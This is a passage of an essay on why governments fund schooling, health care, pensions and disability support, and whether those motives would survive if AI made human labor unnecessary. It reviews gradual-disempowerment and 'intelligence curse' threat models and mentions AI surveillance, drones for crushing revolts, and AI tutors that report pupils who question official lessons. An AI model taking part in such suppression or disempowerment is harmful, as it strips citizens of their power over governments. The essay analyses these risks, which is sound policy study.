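Some retired American officers asked for more than this. In 2010 *Too Fat to Fight*, a report by their group Mission: Readiness, called for healthier school meals, and Congress raised the nutritional standards that year. But the army can meet its needs by training somewhat more than 10,000 applicants a year, without improving the diet of millions of children.

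Drones could reduce the number of soldiers an army needs and change the skills it looks for. In September 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring drones and robots into all the armed services, along with new military job categories for people who work with them (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). A memo of November 30 set October 1, 2027 as the date for the command to begin operating, but creating it requires authorization from Congress (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

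So far, drones have increased armies' need for people more than they have reduced it. Russia and Ukraine use them in enormous numbers, yet each still has hundreds of thousands of soldiers, and in 2024 Ukraine lowered the minimum age for mobilization from 27 to 25. Denmark has created a drone platoon for conscripts. According to the Croatian Ministry of Defence's *Croatia Introduces Mandatory Military Service*, Croatia teaches recruits to use drones during their two months of basic training. This suggests that operating a drone does not necessarily take a long education.

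### Pensions and medical care for the retired

Retired people receive far more public money than they did when armies were at their largest. OECD countries spend about 8 percent of GDP on public pensions on average, and Italy spends about 16 percent. People aged 65 and over make up about 18 percent of the OECD's population. If they receive three times as much health spending per head as younger people, as Bharti and colleagues estimate, their share of the total is

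(0.18 × 3) / (0.18 × 3 + 0.82) ≈ 40 percent

In the United States, the official figure for 2020 was 37 percent.

Workers may support this spending because they expect to be old themselves, an argument the economist Edgar Browning set out in 1975. Suppose people work from 25 to 65 and then draw a pension for 20 years, so that there are two workers for each pensioner. If each worker pays 6,000 a year, each pensioner receives 12,000.

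| Age now | Still to pay | Still to receive |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 240,000 | 240,000 |
| 45 | 120,000 | 240,000 |
| 65 | 0 | 240,000 |

A 45-year-old who votes to abolish the pension system would save 120,000 in future contributions but lose twice as much in pension. He can't recover his past contributions either way. Even if people could earn 3 percent interest on their own savings, anyone over about 43 would still be better off keeping the system. In many rich countries, more than half of voters are older than that.

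This gives voters a selfish reason to pay for people who no longer work, but only if they trust later generations to do the same. A worker who expected the system to collapse before he retired would be better off if he stopped paying now. People may also support pensions because they would otherwise have to support their own parents, or because they think the old have earned them.

If labor were no longer needed, nobody would have wages from which to pay pension contributions. The money would have to come from the owners of machines, who would not need a public pension in old age and so would lack Browning's reason to pay for one.

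Pensioners have suffered before when the money from workers and firms ran short. In 1996 the Russian government was failing to collect much of its tax and fell months behind on pensions for millions of people. The economists Robert Jensen and Kaspar Richter found that the affected households lost about a quarter of their income, ate less and bought less medicine, and that men who went unpaid were more likely to die over the next two years. Russia held elections and its pensioners voted in large numbers, but this did not protect them when revenue ran short. The government cleared the arrears in 1997.

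### People with severe disabilities

Nazi Germany treated the cost of people who could not work as a reason to kill them. A propaganda poster from the 1930s put the lifetime cost of a man with a hereditary illness at 60,000 Reichsmarks, with the message that this was the reader's money too. A school mathematics book included a problem on how many houses the state could build for the price of an asylum.

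In 1939 the Nazi regime began sending institutions forms for reporting each patient's diagnosis, length of stay and kind of work. Doctors used the answers to choose whom to murder, and from January 1940 staff killed patients in gas chambers at six sites. Historians who examined the surviving patient files found that the ability to do useful work was one of the most important influences on who lived.

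The program's staff recorded 70,273 people killed by the end of August 1941. They calculated that these deaths would save the state 885 million Reichsmarks over ten years, or about 3.50 a day for each victim, and listed the food that the victims would no longer eat.

Hitler stopped the gassings in August 1941, after the killings became widely known and people began to protest. Clemens von Galen, the Catholic bishop of Münster, had warned in a sermon that the same reasoning would threaten everyone who became unproductive, including badly wounded soldiers. But doctors and nurses continued to kill patients with drugs and starvation. By 1945, the regime and its helpers had murdered roughly 250,000 disabled people.

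Besides saving money, the Nazis wanted to eliminate hereditary illness and free hospital beds for the wounded, and they killed Jewish patients whether or not they could work. But Germany's general need for labor did not protect people who could not work. The country was so short of workers at the time that it was bringing in foreigners by force.

Many countries now give disabled people legal rights that do not depend on what they can produce. More than 180 states have joined the 2006 UN convention that recognizes disabled people's rights to education, health care and an adequate standard of living, though many fall far short of it. OECD governments spend about 2 percent of GDP on cash benefits and services for people who are disabled or too ill to work.

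The United States went furthest in providing schooling without expecting a return. In 1970 its schools taught only about one in five disabled children. Parents sued, and in 1975 Congress required states to offer every disabled child a free public education. A school district in New Hampshire still refused to teach Timothy W., a boy with severe brain damage, because it believed he could not benefit. In 1989 a federal appeals court ruled that the district had to educate him because the law covered all disabled children without requiring them to prove they could learn.

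Neither taxes nor profits can explain that ruling, although most disabled pupils have milder conditions and many will work. Disabled people and their families had the rights to organize, sue and vote, which Nazi Germany had taken away. Other voters also have a selfish reason to support them, because anyone can have a disabled child or a serious accident.

Such support can still stop a government from cutting benefits. In 2025 Britain's government proposed to make its main disability benefit harder to get, which would have saved billions of pounds. It dropped that part of the bill after more than 100 of its own members of Parliament threatened to rebel. Most of these members represented far more people with jobs than people on the benefit.

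### Coal and steel towns after the jobs went

Miners who lost their jobs had once been needed, and many lived in towns with no other large employer. Their health care after that depended on who had been paying for it. In the mid-1950s the American miners' union opened ten hospitals in Kentucky, Virginia and West Virginia, using a fund that received a fixed sum for every ton of coal sold. As the industry declined, the fund ran short of money. It withdrew medical coverage from many unemployed miners and announced in 1962 that it would close some of the hospitals. A new nonprofit took over the hospitals with the help of government money.

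Public transfers rose as coal jobs disappeared. The economists Dan Black, Kermit Daniel and Seth Sanders studied coal counties in four American states during the boom of the 1970s and the bust of the 1980s. They found that disability payments fell when mining wages were high and rose when wages dropped. Many British miners who lost their jobs in the 1980s and 1990s moved onto sickness benefits and did not appear in the unemployment figures.

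The transfers did not prevent serious harm to health. Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter followed men in Pennsylvania who had held steady jobs until mass layoffs in the 1970s and 1980s, when the state's steel industry was collapsing. In the year after losing their jobs, these men died at a rate 50 to 100 percent higher than would otherwise be expected. Their death rate was still 10 to 15 percent higher twenty years later.

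In Britain's former coalfields, about 12 percent of residents said in the 2011 census that a long-term health problem limited their activities a lot, compared with about 9 percent nationally. Mine closures are only part of the explanation, because mining itself damages lungs and joints, and healthy young people were more likely to move away.

Schools stayed open during the bust, and Black, Sanders and Terra McKinnish found that high school enrollment in the coal counties of Kentucky and Pennsylvania rose. It had fallen during the boom, when teenagers could earn good money without a diploma. The loss of mining jobs gave these teenagers more reason to study because educated people could still get other jobs, often elsewhere.

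Germany's Ruhr region had no university when its coal industry began to decline in the late 1950s. The state government then opened one in Bochum in 1965 and one in Dortmund in 1968, followed by others in Essen and Duisburg. It invested in miners' children partly because it expected new industries to need them. It would not have had that reason if machines could have done both the old jobs and the new ones.

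### Whose labor paid

In all of these cases, other people's work funded most of the spending. Personal income taxes and social security contributions supply about half of tax revenue in OECD countries, and people also pay much of their sales tax out of wages. When a village's mine closed, the British government could support the village because people in London and Leeds were still working.

Those workers also had political power, and many had reasons to use it for people who could not work. A pensioner may have a daughter who teaches, and a disabled child may have a father who drives a train. Unions with working members can campaign or strike for members who have lost their jobs. If no one's labor were needed, the daughter, the father and the union members would be asking for support themselves.

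## Which provision would keep a reason if labor were unneeded

Some writers on AI expect machines to make nearly everyone's labor unnecessary, and they conclude that governments would stop investing in people. Critics answer that people would still vote and own property. Greater wealth and cheaper services could also keep schools and clinics open even if governments had little reason to pay for them.

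### The argument from lost incentives

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that states and companies look after ordinary people because they bring in taxes or profits and can affect who stays in power. If AI did every job better and more cheaply, people would no longer bring in money. Governments would get their revenue from taxes on companies that make or use AI, much as rentier states get theirs from oil, and would earn nothing back from spending on schools or unemployment benefits. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022, while Norway gets about 30 percent of its revenue from oil. Drago and Laine would treat a shift toward a revenue mix like Norway's as a sign that the problem had begun.

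They expect AI to weaken the incentive more than oil has. Gulf rulers educate citizens partly because the oil will run out, whereas AI would not. Oil states also need people to staff their ministries and armies, and AI could eventually do that work.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone tries to seize power. They argue that governments serve people partly because people vote, but also because governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and officials and soldiers can refuse orders. Replacing them with AI may look sensible at each step, and a government that held back could fall behind its rivals. In a milder outcome, people live well on dividends or state payments but lose their influence. In a worse one, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until people cannot afford necessities.

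David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, argued in an interview with Wilbin that schooling and political rights spread because they made countries richer and stronger in war, and that AI could take over both production and fighting. But many governments built schools to teach obedience long before most citizens could vote, so they had at least one reason to provide schooling that did not depend on output or armies.

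In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) explores a worst case, which he considers unlikely, in which elites dismantle public schools, health care and pensions and pay only for services that their own circle uses. He also describes how even a well-meaning government could lose tax revenue. A family that owns a car factory now pays corporate tax on its profits, payroll tax on its workers and sales tax on what it buys. If it used the factory to build robots that grew its food and cleaned its house, it would no longer buy or sell anything, and those taxes would raise no money. The government could still tax the land and the factory, but it would need the power to collect from very rich families.

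The comparison with oil supports a weaker claim than the one Drago and Laine make. They quote research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies that each received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year in resource rents between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Resource rents evidently allowed rulers to neglect their people but did not force them to. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) wrongly describes most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty.

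Eibl and Hertog find that threats of revolt led several Gulf monarchies to build welfare states. Drago and Laine accept this but doubt that it would happen again, because AI could detect nearly every plot and cheap drones could defeat an uprising. Their argument therefore requires people to lose both their economic value and their power to threaten a government. If people lost only their economic value, rulers would still have a reason to provide for them.

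### Replies

The most detailed reply, a set of rough notes called *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, points out that income from AI has to go to someone. Even if wages disappeared, some people would own the machines, and governments could tax any income AI systems earned for themselves at more than 50% and give the money to people. The leaders of the main states and AI companies would also want to keep control, and obedient AI would help them. The paper concludes that power is much more likely to end up with a few people than to be lost by everyone.

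That is a good answer to the fear that all of humanity would lose control, but it does little for a child whose parents own no machines. The same notes say there is a real risk that governments could lose their incentive to serve ordinary citizens.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) is more optimistic about the prospects of people without capital. It argues that humans will keep the power to vote, choose representatives and regulate AI, and that governments could direct money to those who lose their jobs. This is a strong reply in a country with secure elections, since retired voters already receive pensions and medical care without working. But it assumes that a government that lost an election would leave office even if workers could no longer strike.

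Kulveit and colleagues argue that if most people lived on state payments, the government would have economic power over them, whereas taxpayers have some economic power over the government. A voter whose whole income came from the state might hesitate to oppose the government.

The two sides also disagree about whether a slow change leaves time to wait. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that people will see the problem developing and can deal with it then, with AI's help. *Position* argues that governments must pass taxes on AI before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. People may notice the problem in time, but that would help them only while they could still make a government act.

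Researchers have also begun to model how governments could share the gains from AI. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) calculates how capable AI must be before a government can fund a given payment to everyone. That level is lower where the state captures more of the profits from AI and where AI automates more of the economy, so two countries with the same technology could afford very different payments. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) compares policies when AI is only a tool, when it automates some essential tasks, and when it automates all of them. Such calculations can show what a government could afford, but its rulers might not want to pay even if they easily could.

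### The six motives without labor

The table takes the six reasons for state provision and asks what would happen to each. "Labor" here includes soldiers' work.

| Motive | Does it need labor? | What it mainly supports | What could replace the people or the provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax revenue | Yes, apart from savings on later medical care | Schooling, children's medical care, infection control | Taxes on AI companies and owners of machines |
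| Employers' profits | Yes | Technical and secondary schooling, infection control near workplaces | AI systems and robots |
| Mass armies | Yes | Basic schooling, children's health, support for veterans | Autonomous weapons |
| Obedience and national loyalty | No | Basic schooling, with little mathematics or science | Surveillance, broadcasting, AI propaganda |
| Fear of infection | No, but work brings rich and poor into contact | Clean water, sewers, vaccines | Private water supplies, separate districts, better vaccines for those who can pay |
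| Political support | Not directly, but strikes and soldiers' refusals make it stronger | All four kinds, especially income support and medical care for the old | Automated police, payments to a small group of supporters |

Schooling would lose the most reasons for state funding. Taxes, profits and armies all give governments reasons to teach useful skills, and those reasons would disappear. Parents might still vote for good schools, and a government might still want to teach loyalty, but teaching loyalty would not require pupils to learn much.

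Surveillance could weaken even that reason. Carvalho cites research showing that local governments in China responded to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems, and that the systems helped suppress further unrest.

States would still have a reason to pay for infection control, which is fairly cheap, unless the rich lived apart from the poor or found ways to protect only themselves.

Governments would still have most of their reasons to fund medical care for old people and income support, but without workers' taxes they would have to collect far more from the owners of machines. An elected government might have the strongest reason to do this and also face the strongest opposition from the owners.

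A single technology could weaken several motives at once. Autonomous weapons would weaken the military motive by replacing recruits, and the political motive by replacing soldiers who might side with protesters.

### The school that no longer pays

A state could lose its financial reason to educate a child long before machines replaced the child's parents at work. In the earlier example, the state spends 99,500 in present value on twelve years of schooling and collects 116,700 in present value from an extra 7,200 a year in tax over a forty-year career.

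Suppose that AI will end these earnings gains 20 years from now. A six-year-old who starts school today will finish at 18 and have only eight years of higher earnings:

revenue = 7,200 × (1 − 1/1.03⁸) / 0.03 × 1/1.03¹² ≈ 35,400

The treasury would lose about 64,100 on the child. If it expected this, it would have no fiscal reason to pay for the schooling today, even if every adult still had a job. Kulveit and colleagues call a similar response by firms and individuals "anticipatory disinvestment". People stop developing skills they expect AI to replace, which makes the replacement more likely.

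A treasury would not need to be certain. If it saw a chance *q* that the gains would stop in 20 years, and otherwise expected them to last a full career, its expected revenue would be

116,700 − 81,300 × *q*

This falls below the cost once *q* passes about 21 percent. The threshold is low because the original surplus was small. Schooling that returned 2 for every 1 spent would still be worth paying for until *q* passed about 72 percent.

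The youngest pupils would lose their fiscal value first. A 16-year-old needs only two more years of school and would then have 18 working years before the gains stopped. A government that reasoned this way might stop admitting six-year-olds while keeping the upper grades open.

Few governments look far enough ahead to count the revenue they will get from today's six-year-olds. Those that don't must already have other reasons to teach these children, and might not react if they could no longer expect that revenue.

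AI could also make schooling cheaper. Suppose, for illustration, that AI tutors cut its cost by 80 percent, to 2,000 a year. The full twelve years would then cost 19,900 in present value.

| Case | Cost | Extra tax | Result for the treasury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings gains last a full career | 99,500 | 116,700 | +17,200 |
| Gains stop in 20 years | 99,500 | 35,400 | −64,100 |
| Gains stop in 20 years, cheap tutoring | 19,900 | 35,400 | +15,500 |
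| No earnings gain | 99,500 | 0 | −99,500 |
| No earnings gain, cheap tutoring | 19,900 | 0 | −19,900 |

With cheap tutoring, schooling pays off again even if the gains last only eight years. It would stop paying off if the yearly gain in earnings fell from 24,000 to below about 13,500. That could easily happen, because AI may be best at teaching the subjects where it is also best at replacing workers.

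*Training for Obsolescence?* (2025) models this trap. A planner who notices only that AI teaches a skill well gives that skill more hours, even though AI is also lowering the wage for it. The extra hours come from other lessons, and pupils also learn fewer non-cognitive skills. A planner who understood the whole effect would give the skill fewer hours. A government could therefore cut the cost of its schools and still lose money on them, because they would be teaching skills that nobody needed.

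If schooling added nothing to earnings, a ruler would pay for it only if he valued its other effects at 19,900 or more per child. This value, *V* in his spending condition, could come from parents' votes, pupils' loyalty, his reputation abroad or his concern for children.

### Cheap provision and a ruler's choice

Even a weak reason would be enough for a much richer state to keep paying for a service. Suppose schools take 5 percent of a country's output. If output grew tenfold, the number of children stayed the same and the cost per child fell by 80 percent, the same schooling would take 0.1 percent. A ruler would hardly notice the expense and might pay it to avoid conflict with parents.

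Income support would be harder to sustain, because far more people would need it. In a country of 100 million people with an output of 2 trillion, paying 20 million people 10,000 a year takes 10 percent of output. Paying everyone would take 50 percent, which the country could hardly afford. With ten times the output, it would take only 5 percent, though the owners of the machines would have to give up more than they would for schools.

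Medical care falls somewhere between. AI could make diagnosis and drug development much cheaper, and nurses might accept low pay if they had few other job options. But hospitals also need land, electricity and materials. Kulveit and colleagues expect that AI businesses could compete with people for these resources, so physical necessities could become expensive even as lessons and entertainment became cheap.

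Rivalry between countries could push states to cut any spending that did not make them stronger. Drago and Laine give the example of bronze, which was so scarce that only a small elite could fight with bronze weapons and ride chariots, and they held power. Iron later allowed much larger armies, and inequality fell. By the same reasoning, a military technology that needed very few people would favor states that spent little on everyone else. Drago and Laine also warn that a country that taxed AI companies to pay everyone an income could fall behind others.

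How much that matters depends on the cost. Schooling that took 0.1 percent of output would barely slow a country down, but a government in an arms race might want to cut income support that took 5 percent. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that competition is unlikely to force leaders into choices they do not want, because only a few states and companies lead in AI and they could reach agreements. But those agreements could protect the leaders without protecting everyone else's benefits.

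AI tutors could also make schooling more useful to a ruler who wanted obedience. Human teachers have sometimes ignored the curriculum or taught pupils to oppose the government. An AI tutor could give the approved lesson to every child and report those who questioned it. Such a ruler might keep every child in school cheaply, so enrollment would be an even worse measure than it is now of how well a state treated its children.

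A ruler with only weak motives for providing services may continue if they are cheap, but their low cost does not strengthen his motives. If schooling adds nothing to earnings, he saves 19,900 per child by closing the schools and loses only the popularity or satisfaction they gave him. He may pay for decades and then change his mind, or his successor may not share his tastes. He can also pay only for families he considers loyal.

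Elections would limit a state's freedom to stop providing health care and education if voters could enforce the results. A belief that children deserve an education would also limit it, if that belief were widely shared at least among the people who controlled the money. Provision could be very generous under either limit, but people without power or property would still depend on other people's willingness to continue it.

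### When AI replaces only some workers

AI may take over some work long before it takes over all of it. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* notes, for example, that manual work may take longer to automate than mental work. A state might then gain less from training accountants but still need nurses and electricians, so it would have a fiscal reason to change what it teaches rather than stop teaching.

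Partial automation could strain public budgets even while wages rose. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) models the 27 countries of the European Union, which tax labor at about 37 percent and capital at about 20 percent. In its main scenario, machines take over an extra 5 percent of tasks in private business and 2.5 percent in public services such as health care and education. The results depend on what governments do with those services.

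| | Services grow as people demand more | Services stay as they are |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in output | 12.3% | 14.0% |
| Growth in public services | 11.3% | 0% |
| Change in the deficit, as a share of output | +0.87 points | −1.54 points |

The deficit rises mostly because tax revenue falls behind output by nearly 0.8 points. About 4.5 percent of income moves from workers to owners of capital, whose tax rate on it is roughly 17 points lower. Higher wages also make public services more expensive, but this adds less than 0.1 points to the deficit. Governments could expand services by 7.3 percent without increasing the deficit, which is an improvement but less than people would want.

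The model assumes that everyone keeps a job, which makes things easier for governments. It also assumes at first that people in the country own the machines. Bastani and colleagues find that if foreigners owned the new capital, the deficit would rise even if services did not grow, because much of the income would escape tax. Countries without large AI companies could face this problem while their citizens' work was still valuable. Governments could respond by taxing capital more, but the study does not predict what they would choose.

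Legal rights could protect provision during such a squeeze. Washington State's constitution makes education the state's "paramount duty". In 2012 the state's supreme court ruled that the legislature was underfunding schools, and from 2015 it fined the state $100,000 a day. The legislature added billions of dollars, and the court ended the case in 2018. The court could enforce the duty without showing that the schooling would repay its cost.

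It took six years, though, in a state whose politicians accepted that they had to obey the courts. A legislature with enough support can also change the law, and a government short of money can delay what it owes. Kulveit and colleagues add that if AI systems came to write and interpret much of the law, citizens might find it harder to use their rights without AI's help.

Teachers, doctors and nurses would also resist cuts, because their wages depend on this spending. In 2018 about 20,000 teachers in West Virginia went on strike, closed schools in all 55 counties for nine school days, and won a 5 percent raise. A strike like this puts pressure on a government partly because parents cannot easily go to work when schools are closed. It would put much less pressure on the government if parents had no jobs and AI tutors could give the lessons.

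Staff could still matter as voters. A government might even keep schools and hospitals fully staffed to give people an income, as Gulf governments do with many public jobs. But staff who protected their jobs by keeping AI out would keep provision expensive, so schooling in the example would not get the lower costs that could save it.

### What has happened so far

Labor is still widely needed. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no sign that AI had displaced people across the economy. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

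The Chinese news site Huxiu (2026) reports that employers widened the gap mainly by hiring fewer people, not by dismissing them, so the 19 percent figure does not mean that that share of young people lost their jobs to AI. Huxiu puts the gap at about 15 percent in July 2025. It also reports the study's cautions that the gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, that part of it began before generative AI was widespread, and that it is larger in these payroll records than in some national surveys. SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, notes that other researchers have found similar falls in the hiring of young, exposed workers in the United States and Britain.

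Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no corresponding rise in unemployment. In the summer of 2026, recent graduates' unemployment rate was not unusually high compared with earlier summers, and it had not risen significantly relative to the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but were not looking for one added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate had not risen significantly either. Both findings can be true, because a graduate who cannot find work as a programmer may take a job less exposed to AI.

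The earnings gain from schooling matters most to a treasury, and it has begun to change in some jobs. Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero (2026), in *Practice Makes Perfect*, compared American workers in the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI with those in the least exposed quarter, from 2018 to June 2026. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, each extra year of schooling went with about 7.5 percent higher pay in the most exposed occupations. That return has since fallen by 0.55 percentage points relative to the return in the least exposed occupations, a drop of about 7 percent from its earlier level.

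Levy Yeyati and colleagues suggest that AI now supplies much of the written knowledge that people used to get from school, while judgment learned on the job has become more valuable. An extra year of experience raised pay by 0.26 points more than before for people three years into their careers, but by 0.12 points less for those with 25 years behind them, perhaps because some of what older workers know applies to the old way of doing the job. The researchers found no such fall in the return to schooling when they tested the start of the pandemic as the date of change, and the fall remained when they accounted for each occupation's earlier pattern. The study compares people within the same occupation, so it leaves out any help schooling gives in entering a better-paid one.

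If the return fell by the same proportion for all workers, the extra tax in the schooling example would drop from 116,700 to about 108,200. The treasury would still get its money back, but its surplus would be half as large.
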